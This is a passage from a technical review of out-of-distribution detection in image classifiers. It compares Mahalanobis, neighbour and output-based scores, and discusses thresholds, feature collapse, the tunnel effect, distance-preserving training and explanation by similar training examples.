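This doesn't hold for every network. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested the neighbour score on a vision transformer and got an AUROC of 0.778 with all the training data, but worse-than-chance values of 0.370 with 10% and 0.448 with 1%. They attribute this to hubs, which can make unfamiliar images look close to the training data. The choice of k may also matter. One per cent of ImageNet is about 13 images per class, so any k above 13 must include neighbours from other classes. The AUROC for Mahalanobis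 distance on scaled vectors barely changed, from 0.848 with all the data to 0.841 with 1%, so this method is the safer choice when storage is limited.

### Why vector length breaks the Gaussian model

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others that classify equally well. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of this difference to the lengths of the feature vectors.

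In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length. If a Gaussian vector has 1,000 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its length falls between 30 and 33 about 95% of the time. In SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, vector lengths varied far more than a Gaussian model allows, both within classes and between them.

This also undermines the shared covariance. Suppose class A has a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and class B has a standard deviation of 3. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An input 4 units from A's mean is four of A's standard deviations away, but its squared distance is only 16/5 = 3.2. A fairly ordinary member of B, 4 units from B's mean, has the same squared distance. If B's vectors are also three times as long as A's, dividing each vector by its length makes the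 two spreads roughly equal.

In SwinV2-B, images with short vectors got low Mahalanobis scores whether or not they were familiar. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which helps explain why the score failed on some very easy inputs. In 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, it accepted at least 10% of the images as familiar.

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, scales every vector to unit length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. On SwinV2-B, the number of failed tests fell from 10 to 0, and the class variances moved closer to the shared one. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, the average results were:

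| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 52.7% |
| k-th neighbour | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Scaling improved plain Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. The three exceptions were an ordinary ResNet-50 and two vision transformers whose vector lengths already roughly matched the predictions of a Gaussian model. For one of the transformers, scaling raised FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%.

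These results also change the comparison with the neighbour score. On a ResNet-50 trained to pull examples of the same class together, plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 95.5%, while Mahalanobis++ had 44.5%, slightly better than the neighbour score's 47.0%. At least for this network, the neighbour score's large advantage came from scaling, not from avoiding the Gaussian assumption.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, which leaves the vector unchanged when β is 0 and gives it unit length when β is 1. They choose β using only in-distribution data, and this usually works better than a fixed β. *MahaVar* (2026) keeps unit length but also uses the distances to class means other than the nearest. A familiar image tends to be much closer to one class mean than to the rest,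 which may not be true of an unfamiliar image.

### Comparison with output-based scores

The top softmax probability is no longer the strongest output-based score. Liang, Hou and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that softmax discards the logits' overall size. The energy score keeps it by taking the logarithm of Σ e^(z_j), where z_j is the logit for class j. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a score of 4.1, while logits of 104, 102 and 100 give 104.1, although their softmax probabilities are identical. Activation-shaping methods change the penultimate activations before computing the logits. ReAct caps unusually high values, and SCALE rescales the activations.

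Activation shaping works very well on convolutional networks. In tests by Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, FPR95 on a ResNet-50 was 64.8% for softmax, 57.5% for energy, 30.8% for ReAct and 21.9% for SCALE. Yang and colleagues compared 17 scores on both convolutional networks and transformers. Their AUROCs for three ImageNet classifiers, averaged over eight OOD datasets, include:

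| Score | Reference data | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Swin-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | none | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | none | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| SCALE | none | 0.867 | 0.710 | 0.850 |
| k-th neighbour | 1% | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| k-th neighbour | all | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.859 |
| Mahalanobis | 1% | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
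| Mahalanobis, unit length | 1% | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | all | 0.839 | 0.848 | 0.902 |

SCALE has the highest AUROC in this table on ResNet-50 but the lowest on ViT-B/16, apart from the neighbour score with 1% of the data. Mahalanobis distance on scaled vectors has the highest AUROC on both transformers. On ResNet-50, it is only slightly better than the energy score, which needs no reference data.

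Yang and colleagues conclude that scores based on representations degrade most in the move from convolutional networks to transformers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which covers 21 detectors, reports nearly the opposite. On newer architectures, it found that the neighbour score and relative Mahalanobis held up comparatively well, while activation shaping got much worse. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the amount of reference data, since Yang and colleagues' main comparison used only 1% of ImageNet for the neighbour score. With all the data, the neighbour score loses 0.017 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, while SCALE loses 0.157.

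SCALE probably declined because its designers worked mainly with ResNets. In a convolutional network, many activations are zero after ReLU, and unfamiliar images tend to produce a few large spikes, which shaping can remove. Transformer activations don't have this pattern. *ICONIC-444* (2026) makes a similar point about OOD detectors in general and finds that larger or newer networks aren't necessarily better at detection.

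Distance scores also do better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues' scaled Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.897 on images of house numbers, compared with 0.835 for the energy score. On CIFAR-10, whose objects are much more like the training classes, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.716 and the energy score 0.792. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) likewise reports that distance-based methods rank near the top on far-OOD images for two transformers, but that many standard methods do worse on near-OOD images.

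Combining scores can help when they fail on different inputs. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2024) adds a Mahalanobis score to a neighbour score. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this combination was the best of the 17 methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 (0.877) but reached only 0.712 on ViT-B/16 with 1% of the data. Yang and colleagues' own method, CORE, combines energy with the direction of the part of the vector that doesn't affect the predicted class's logit. CORE had the best average, 0.849, but its lead over scaled Mahalanobis distance (0.836) is small given that its inventors ran the tests.

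### Setting a threshold

Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a score requires a threshold above which an input counts as unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual rule for setting this threshold for the neighbour score. The rule computes the k-th-neighbour distance of each of n reference examples, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 examples and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 950th distance.

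Like DkNN's calibration set, these examples should be new to the network. Even then, the false-alarm rate depends on which examples are sampled. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) therefore uses a somewhat stricter standard for raising an alarm, so that the rate stays below the target with high probability.

In-distribution data are enough to control false alarms. But *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that weighing false alarms against missed out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs requires examples of OOD inputs. A 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, or that 95% of its alarms are correct.

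### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d the share of those that the detector catches and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Take a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 65% of OOD inputs, about the average for Mahalanobis++ in the 44-network test. Out of 100,000 inputs:

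| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,500 | 4,500 | 59% |
| 1% | 650 | 4,950 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 4,995 | 1.3% |

When 1% of inputs are OOD, even a detector that caught all of them would be right in only 17% of its alarms, so improving that figure requires fewer false alarms. For half the alarms to be right while the detector still catches 65% of OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.66%. A stricter threshold would achieve that rate but would also miss more OOD inputs. It would also be harder to set accurately, because with 1,000 held-out images it would depend on the six or seven highest scores.

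In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of detectors for AI-generated images had about nine times the false-alarm rate of one detector used alone. If 1% of images were AI-generated, only 13% of the combination's alarms would be right, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, so a detector can score well on a benchmark and still raise mostly false alarms in use if OOD inputs are rare. Five thousand extra checks may be acceptable if another program does them, but not if a doctor has to look at each image. When people review the alarms, their answers can improve the detector. *ASAT* (2025) uses such feedback to update the score and the threshold as new kinds of OOD input appear.

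## What later layers discard and whether earlier layers can supply it

No threshold can separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if both have the same representations. This can easily happen, because training a classifier only encourages it to keep features that separate its own classes. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks might rely on height and the shape of the back, and a garden shed could then get nearly the same representation as a truck.

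Li and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier's layers or outputs is flawed in principle, so better scoring methods can't fix it. Their network, trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, placed dogs among the cats. Poor training doesn't explain this failure, because the network was 95% accurate on its own classes.

### Missing features and irrelevant features

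A distance measured in one layer can fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from training data for two reasons. The layer may lack any feature that distinguishes them, a problem Li and colleagues call indistinguishable features, or it may have such features but also many irrelevant ones that outweigh them in the distance.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give a simple example of a missing feature. Each input has two numbers, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label depends only on the sign of the first (apart from a little noise). The best classifier ignores the second number. If a layer keeps only the first, the input (1, 1000) becomes 1, which is perfectly ordinary, and no distance computed from that layer can reveal the 1,000.

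Irrelevant features cause a different problem. Suppose a layer has 100 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones only by a shift of four standard deviations in the first direction. The other 99 directions add so much variation to the Mahalanobis distance that its AUROC is only about 0.77. Using the first direction alone would raise the AUROC above 0.99. But for unfamiliar inputs shifted in the second direction instead, using only the first would lower it from 0.77 to 0.5.

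Li and colleagues measured both problems in two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. To look for missing features, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using their penultimate-layer representations, then tested it on new images from the same sources. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar examples to train on. It still made errors on the harder image collections, especially ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures resemble ImageNet's but belong to none of its 1,000 classes.

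They describe the oracle's errors as irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear. If unfamiliar inputs surrounded the familiar ones, a linear rule would fail to separate them, but distance from the mean would work. In their tests on a wider range of models, though, the best existing detector always did worse than the oracle.

To measure the effect of irrelevant features, researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, to familiar and unfamiliar images together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever performed best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so most of the avoidable error came from measuring distance in the wrong directions.

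Which directions were useful depended on the unfamiliar images being detected. In one transformer, 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but considerably worsened detection of textures and nature photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data to cancel shared variation, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

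A more accurate model of the familiar data doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet representations, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As the fit to the familiar images worsened, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Familiar inputs follow a normal curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs ranks new inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar inputs far to the left ranks new inputs by how far right they are, which gives 0.92. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. Which ranking works best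 therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, and that can't be learned from the familiar data.

Output-based scores also have this problem, since the network computes its logits from the same penultimate representation. They also poorly distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label, and the scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

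The objection means that detection can't be guaranteed, but detectors can still be useful. Many work well on far-OOD images, which often differ from the training data in features the classifier happens to keep. Near-OOD images, such as the dogs, are more likely to differ only in features it has dropped.

### The tunnel effect

If a classifier drops features that its task doesn't need, it should be possible to see where. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, fitted linear probes to every layer of image classifiers and found that many networks have two parts. In the early part, which they call the extractor, the classes become linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress the representations while adding little accuracy. They place the start of the tunnel where a probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy:

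| Network | Layers | Tunnel starts, CIFAR-10 | Tunnel starts, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 19 | layer 7 | layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | layer 20 | layer 29 |

Adding layers to fully connected networks lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor, as if the task required a fixed number of extractor layers.

Masarczyk and colleagues also counted the directions in which the representations vary by a non-negligible amount. In the tunnels of fully connected and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, this number fell to about ten, the number of classes. This drop is closely related to the neural collapse that other researchers found in middle layers.

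One experiment tested what the compression removes by fitting new probes to the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The probes' accuracy rose through the earlier layers (the extractor) and fell through the later ones (the tunnel), so the best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and did worse on new data.

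These probes tested whether a layer can separate new classes from one another, whereas a detector has to separate new images from the training images. If a layer mapped all the new classes to a single point far from the training data, the probe would fail but detection would be perfect. The tunnel effect is therefore good evidence that later layers lose features, but only indirect evidence that detection gets worse.

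The effect also depends heavily on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes. For each new dataset they calculated

share retained = probe accuracy at the penultimate layer / probe accuracy at the best layer

If the best layer's probe is right 60% of the time and the penultimate layer's 45%, the network retains 75% of its best probe accuracy. By the paper's definition, a network that retains less than 80% on average has a strong tunnel, and one that retains 95% or more has practically none. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 practically none.

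Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. Increasing the depth of a VGG-style network from 11 layers to 17 lowered it from 89% to 69%. Spreading 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images per class had a relatively small effect. Higher image resolution also weakened the tunnel.

Harun and colleagues then tested eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only two, both versions of ResNet-50, had tunnels, and these were weak. Long tunnels thus occur mainly in networks trained on small images in few classes. OOD detectors are often compared on ResNet-50, so those results may exaggerate how much other ImageNet networks lose in their last layers.

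Li and colleagues' objection can still apply when a network has no tunnel. They found missing features in vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a type of network in which Harun and colleagues found no tunnel. Probe accuracy on new datasets can keep rising to the last layer even if that layer lacks the features needed to recognise a particular unfamiliar class.

### Using earlier layers

By the data processing inequality, an earlier layer has at least as much information as a later one about whether an input is unfamiliar. Features missing from the penultimate layer may therefore still be available earlier. But earlier layers have more variation in colour, position and background, so irrelevant features may be a bigger problem there.

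In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier layers in seven kinds of vision model. Their main model was CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". An existing score, Maximum Concept Matching, is the highest probability after applying softmax to the cosine similarities between the image and all the descriptions. A low score suggests that the image fits none of the classes.

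They computed this score at every layer by passing the layer's representation through the step that CLIP normally applies to its last layer. For models with their own classification layer, they used that layer instead. Single middle layers rarely beat the last one. The middle layers may still contain useful features that this score misses, because training had adapted the final step only to the last layer's output.

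Averaging the scores of several layers worked much better, though the benefit depends on which layers are chosen. Suppose that each of two layers separates familiar from unfamiliar images by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. If their errors are independent, averaging the two scores raises the AUROC to 0.84. If their errors are identical, averaging changes nothing. If the second layer's scores are instead pure noise of the same size, averaging lowers the AUROC to 0.69.

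Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose up to five layers without using any unfamiliar images. For each combination that included the last layer, they made a histogram of the average scores of familiar images and calculated its entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins. They kept the combination with the lowest entropy. This is only a rule of thumb, since a score that was the same for every image would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing. It worked fairly well in practice, however. With ImageNet's classes as the familiar ones and a CLIP model called ViT-B/16, FPR95 changed as follows:

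| Unfamiliar images | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.7% | 16.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| Places (scenes) | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% |
| Average | 42.3% | 30.7% |

More than two-thirds of the average improvement came from textures, and results on SUN got worse. SUN alone doesn't explain that decline, because results on it improved from 41.0% to 29.0% with ViT-B/32, a CLIP model that cuts images into larger patches. On two near-OOD collections, the average for ViT-B/16 fell from 85.1% to 74.8%. This is a clear improvement, but the detector still accepted about three-quarters of the unfamiliar images.

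The gains also depended on the model. Combining layers barely changed the result for the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14 (from 37.2% to 37.1%), and made little difference in vision transformers trained as ordinary classifiers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's larger gains to layers that differ more from one another while still mostly agreeing on the class. The best layers to combine also depended on the familiar data. Only four of the 50 best combinations for ImageNet were also among the 50 best for Pascal VOC, another set of labelled photographs.

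In these results, CLIP compares images with written class descriptions, so "familiar" means that an image fits one of the listed class names. The improvement therefore doesn't show that earlier layers would make distances to stored training images more useful.

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, do compare new images with labelled examples. Their method averages the grids at the end of each of a convolutional network's last three stages, scales the resulting vectors to unit length and computes the mean of each class. A new image's score is its cosine similarity to the closest class mean at each stage, averaged over the three stages. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this worked better than using the penultimate stage alone. The AUROCs for a ResNet-18 show where it helped:

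| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Top softmax probability | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.888 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.729 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.756 | 0.745 |

The method was much better at detecting house numbers but slightly worse at telling the two CIFAR datasets apart. The pattern was similar with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where AUROC rose from 0.748 to 0.961 for textures but only from 0.775 to 0.777 for places.

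Gul and colleagues' comparisons with rival methods are less reliable. They report an FPR95 of 95.9% for ReAct on a ResNet-50, while Hassan and colleagues measured 30.8% on the same type of network. The two tests probably used different weights or settings, and ReAct may have been badly tuned for Gul and colleagues' test.

Earlier layers can therefore supply some missing features, mainly those related to appearance. This fits Mahaut and Baroni's finding that neighbours in early layers tend to share colours and textures. There is much less evidence that earlier layers help when an unfamiliar object looks like a familiar one. A direct test would be to try to detect dogs using the earlier layers of the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, but Li and colleagues used only its penultimate layer. Even if the earlier layers contained the necessary features, the detector would still have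 to separate them from many irrelevant ones.

### Training a network to preserve distances

Another approach is to train the network to keep the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term feature collapse for a network mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same representations as familiar ones. (Neural collapse, by contrast, concerns training examples.) *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two round clusters of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squashed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

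To prevent this, researchers try to make the network satisfy a two-sided Lipschitz condition. For any two inputs x and x′ with representations h(x) and h(x′),

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same representation, and the upper limit prevents small changes to an input from moving its representation too far. For example, if L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2, inputs 10 units apart have representations between 5 and 20 units apart, and inputs 3 units apart have representations between 1.5 and 6 units apart. Because these ranges overlap, the pair of inputs that is closer together can still have representations that are farther apart.

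#### How to enforce the condition

Residual connections make the condition easier to meet. If the correction a block adds changes by at most c times as much as the block's input, with c below 1, the block multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation keeps c small by limiting how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector.

However, the limits get looser with every block. If c is 0.1, ten blocks can multiply distances by anything from 0.35 to 2.6. If c is 0.5, the range is 0.001 to 58, so distances can shrink almost to zero.

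The lower limit also can't hold for every possible image if the representation has fewer dimensions than the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the last layer of the network in the 2021 paper has 640. Any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 640 must map some different inputs to the same point. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimensions. This is plausible for realistic images, which vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, but unfamiliar images may vary in other ways.

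#### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the softmax with distances to class centres. The score for class c is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here h is the input's representation, W_c is a table of weights for the class, e_c is the class centre, n is the number of coordinates in the centre, and σ sets the scale. If σ is 0.1 and the average squared difference per coordinate is 0.01, the score is 0.61. If that average is 0.09, the score falls to 0.01. An input with low scores for every class counts as unfamiliar.

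DUQ discourages collapse with a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores to change at a set rate as the image changes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for this penalty speculative. At each input, the penalty affects only one of the 3,072 perpendicular directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. On a simple two-dimensional problem, though, a penalty that set only an upper limit on the rate gave much worse results than DUQ's.

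DUQ is also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet performed reasonably well only after spectral normalisation replaced the penalty.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), from Liu and colleagues, combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output layer. An ordinary output layer can be confident about inputs far from all the training data, but a Gaussian process becomes less certain as that distance grows. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training example at distance d, its uncertainty is 1 − e^(−d²) on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at 2.

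An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP uses an approximation with a fixed number of random features. The 2021 paper found a serious flaw in this approximation. In a region with no training data, SNGP's uncertainty was high after training on 1,000 examples but low after training on a million, even though none of the extra examples came from that region.

van Amersfoort and colleagues avoided this with a different approximation. They also tested the distance constraint on two existing Gaussian-process methods, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. With the constraint, AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one method and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. However, the unconstrained versions used a VGG-19 and the constrained ones a residual network, so part of the gain may come from the architecture.

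Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers were necessary at all. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to each class in the penultimate layer. The density under these Gaussians is the OOD score. They compared the methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10:

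| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Entropy of five networks' averaged softmax probabilities | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU was the best single-network method, and DUQ did worse than the softmax baseline in every column. DDU differs from the baseline in its training and its score, so this table doesn't show how much the distance constraint contributed.

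*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) examined the constraint more directly and found that it reduced feature collapse, but mostly because of the residual connections, which many ordinary networks already have. The constraint also improved OOD detection on simple tasks. Adding a training objective to reconstruct the input did not prevent collapse.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that small Lipschitz constants can themselves cause collapse, because they concentrate the representations around their mean. This argument is incomplete, because multiplying all distances by the same small factor also concentrates the representations but doesn't change which inputs are farthest away.

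Researchers still use these methods. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies spectral normalisation to avoid feature collapse, and the uncertainty library *probly* (2026) includes DUQ and DDU.

#### Which distances are worth preserving?

Spectral normalisation limits how much the representation changes relative to the distance between raw inputs, which for images is the difference in their pixel values. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change more pixel values than replacing it with a dog of the same colour and shape. Liu and colleagues argue that the upper and lower limits together usually preserve meaningful distances, because the upper limit reduces sensitivity to meaningless changes. But the upper limit also reduces sensitivity to meaningful changes of the same size.

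The training data can't determine which distances to preserve. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that if the second number in the input (1, 1000) is a medical measurement, its value is alarming and the detector should react, but if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the detector should ignore it. The training data and labels could be identical in both cases.

Distance-preserving training therefore helps keep features that would otherwise be lost, but it doesn't help remove irrelevant ones and may keep more of them. It can also conflict with good classification, which often requires ignoring changes such as a shift in an object's position.

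### Pretraining on more varied data

A network trained on many kinds of images needs more features than one trained on a few. If the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had also learned to recognise dogs and foxes, it would probably have kept features that separate both from cats.

Li and colleagues tested how far this helps with twelve models that varied in size and training. The largest was ViT-G/14, a DINOv2 vision transformer trained without labels on a huge set of internet images. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC for telling ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. When the top softmax probability was used as the score, FPR95 was 56% for ViT-G/14, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Larger models had fewer missing features, but on ImageNet-OOD they improved very slowly with size.

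The irrelevant features also remained a problem. In these larger models, the best existing score was still well below the oracle. Li and colleagues closed much of the gap by using the unfamiliar images to choose directions for Mahalanobis distance. More varied training added useful features but did not indicate which ones the detector should use.

They also compared 54 models with different architectures and pretraining data. Detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, but among models with about 75% accuracy or higher, pretraining data mattered more. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes and thousands of others. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from those other classes, so its images were unfamiliar to these models only in that their classes weren't among ImageNet's 1,000.

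This is a legitimate advantage in practice, since someone building a cat detector may well want it to have learned about dogs. But it makes the benchmark a poor test of how the model would handle an object that was also missing from its pretraining data.

### Adding examples of unfamiliar inputs

Earlier layers, distance constraints and broader pretraining can all preserve features that a classifier would otherwise lose, but none of them shows which features will distinguish the next unfamiliar input. The most direct way to find those features is to use examples of unfamiliar inputs, although the examples have to resemble the ones the detector will receive later.

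One such method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to give roughly equal probabilities to all its classes for unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes in a different style or quality, because the network had learned to spread its probabilities across classes for some images that it should have classified.

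A network can instead have an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups. It did much worse on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

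## Whether similar training examples explain a prediction

One way to explain a prediction is to show the training examples closest to the input: the network called this photograph a cat because it resembles these cats. That explanation could mean three different things:

- Similarity: the network represents the photograph and the training cats alike.
- Support: the training cats are good evidence that the photograph shows a cat.
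- Influence: the prediction would have been different if the training set had not included those cats.

A short distance between two inputs in some layer shows only that the network represents them similarly there. For a nearby example to support a prediction, its label must also be correct, and neighbours in that layer must usually share a class. Neither similarity nor support implies that the example influenced the network. Suppose someone adds a cat photograph that the network never trained on to the reference set. It may be the closest match for a new cat photograph and good evidence for the label, but it can't have influenced the network.

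### Duplicates and distant examples

A training example that matches the new input exactly may still have almost no influence on the prediction if the training set contains many copies of it. For example, a model with a single weight w might predict w·x and be trained on n examples that all have x = 1 and a target of 1. Training minimises the sum of ½(w − 1)² over the examples plus a penalty of ½w², so the best weight is n/(n + 1).

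| Copies in the training set | Prediction for x = 1 | After removing one copy | After removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9900 | 0 |

If the training data contains one exact copy of the new input, removing it changes the prediction by 0.5. Removing one of 100 exact copies changes the prediction by only 0.0001, even though that copy is just as similar to the new input and the 100 copies are jointly responsible for the whole prediction.

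A training example can also strongly influence a prediction without being similar to the input. A straight line fitted by least squares to the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (10, 10) predicts 1.16 at x = 2. Deleting the training point at x = 2 raises the prediction to 1.59. Deleting the distant point at x = 10 has a much larger effect, lowering the prediction from 1.16 to 0.

### The photograph labelled "basketball"

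Explanation by example goes back at least to 1999, when Caruana and colleagues suggested explaining a small network's prediction by finding the training examples with the most similar representations. Papernot and McDaniel applied the idea to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. Stock and Cissé had reported that a ResNet trained on ImageNet labelled the photograph "basketball", and they presented this as an example of possible bias related to skin colour.

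Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images in the last hidden layer. These images showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air that looked like the football. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest images all showed white tennis players on green backgrounds, many dressed in white with one hand raised. Papernot and McDaniel conjectured that the ball was important to the original label.

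The crop is the best evidence for this, because the label changed when the image was cropped. It isn't conclusive, since cropping also changes the framing and how much of the background is visible. The neighbours are much weaker evidence, because Papernot and McDaniel searched only within the predicted class and would have found basketball images whatever had caused the label.

The neighbours also don't show whether the network is biased. The man in the photograph was the same in both versions, yet the neighbours went from mostly black players to only white ones. The neighbours' skin colour may therefore largely reflect who appears in each class. But the network could have needed both the ball and the man's skin colour to predict "basketball". Changing his skin colour while keeping the ball would test this directly. Finding out whether the ten basketball images influenced the label would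 require retraining the network without them. Papernot and McDaniel suggested removing or adding training images to reduce bias, but left this to future work.

### Influence functions

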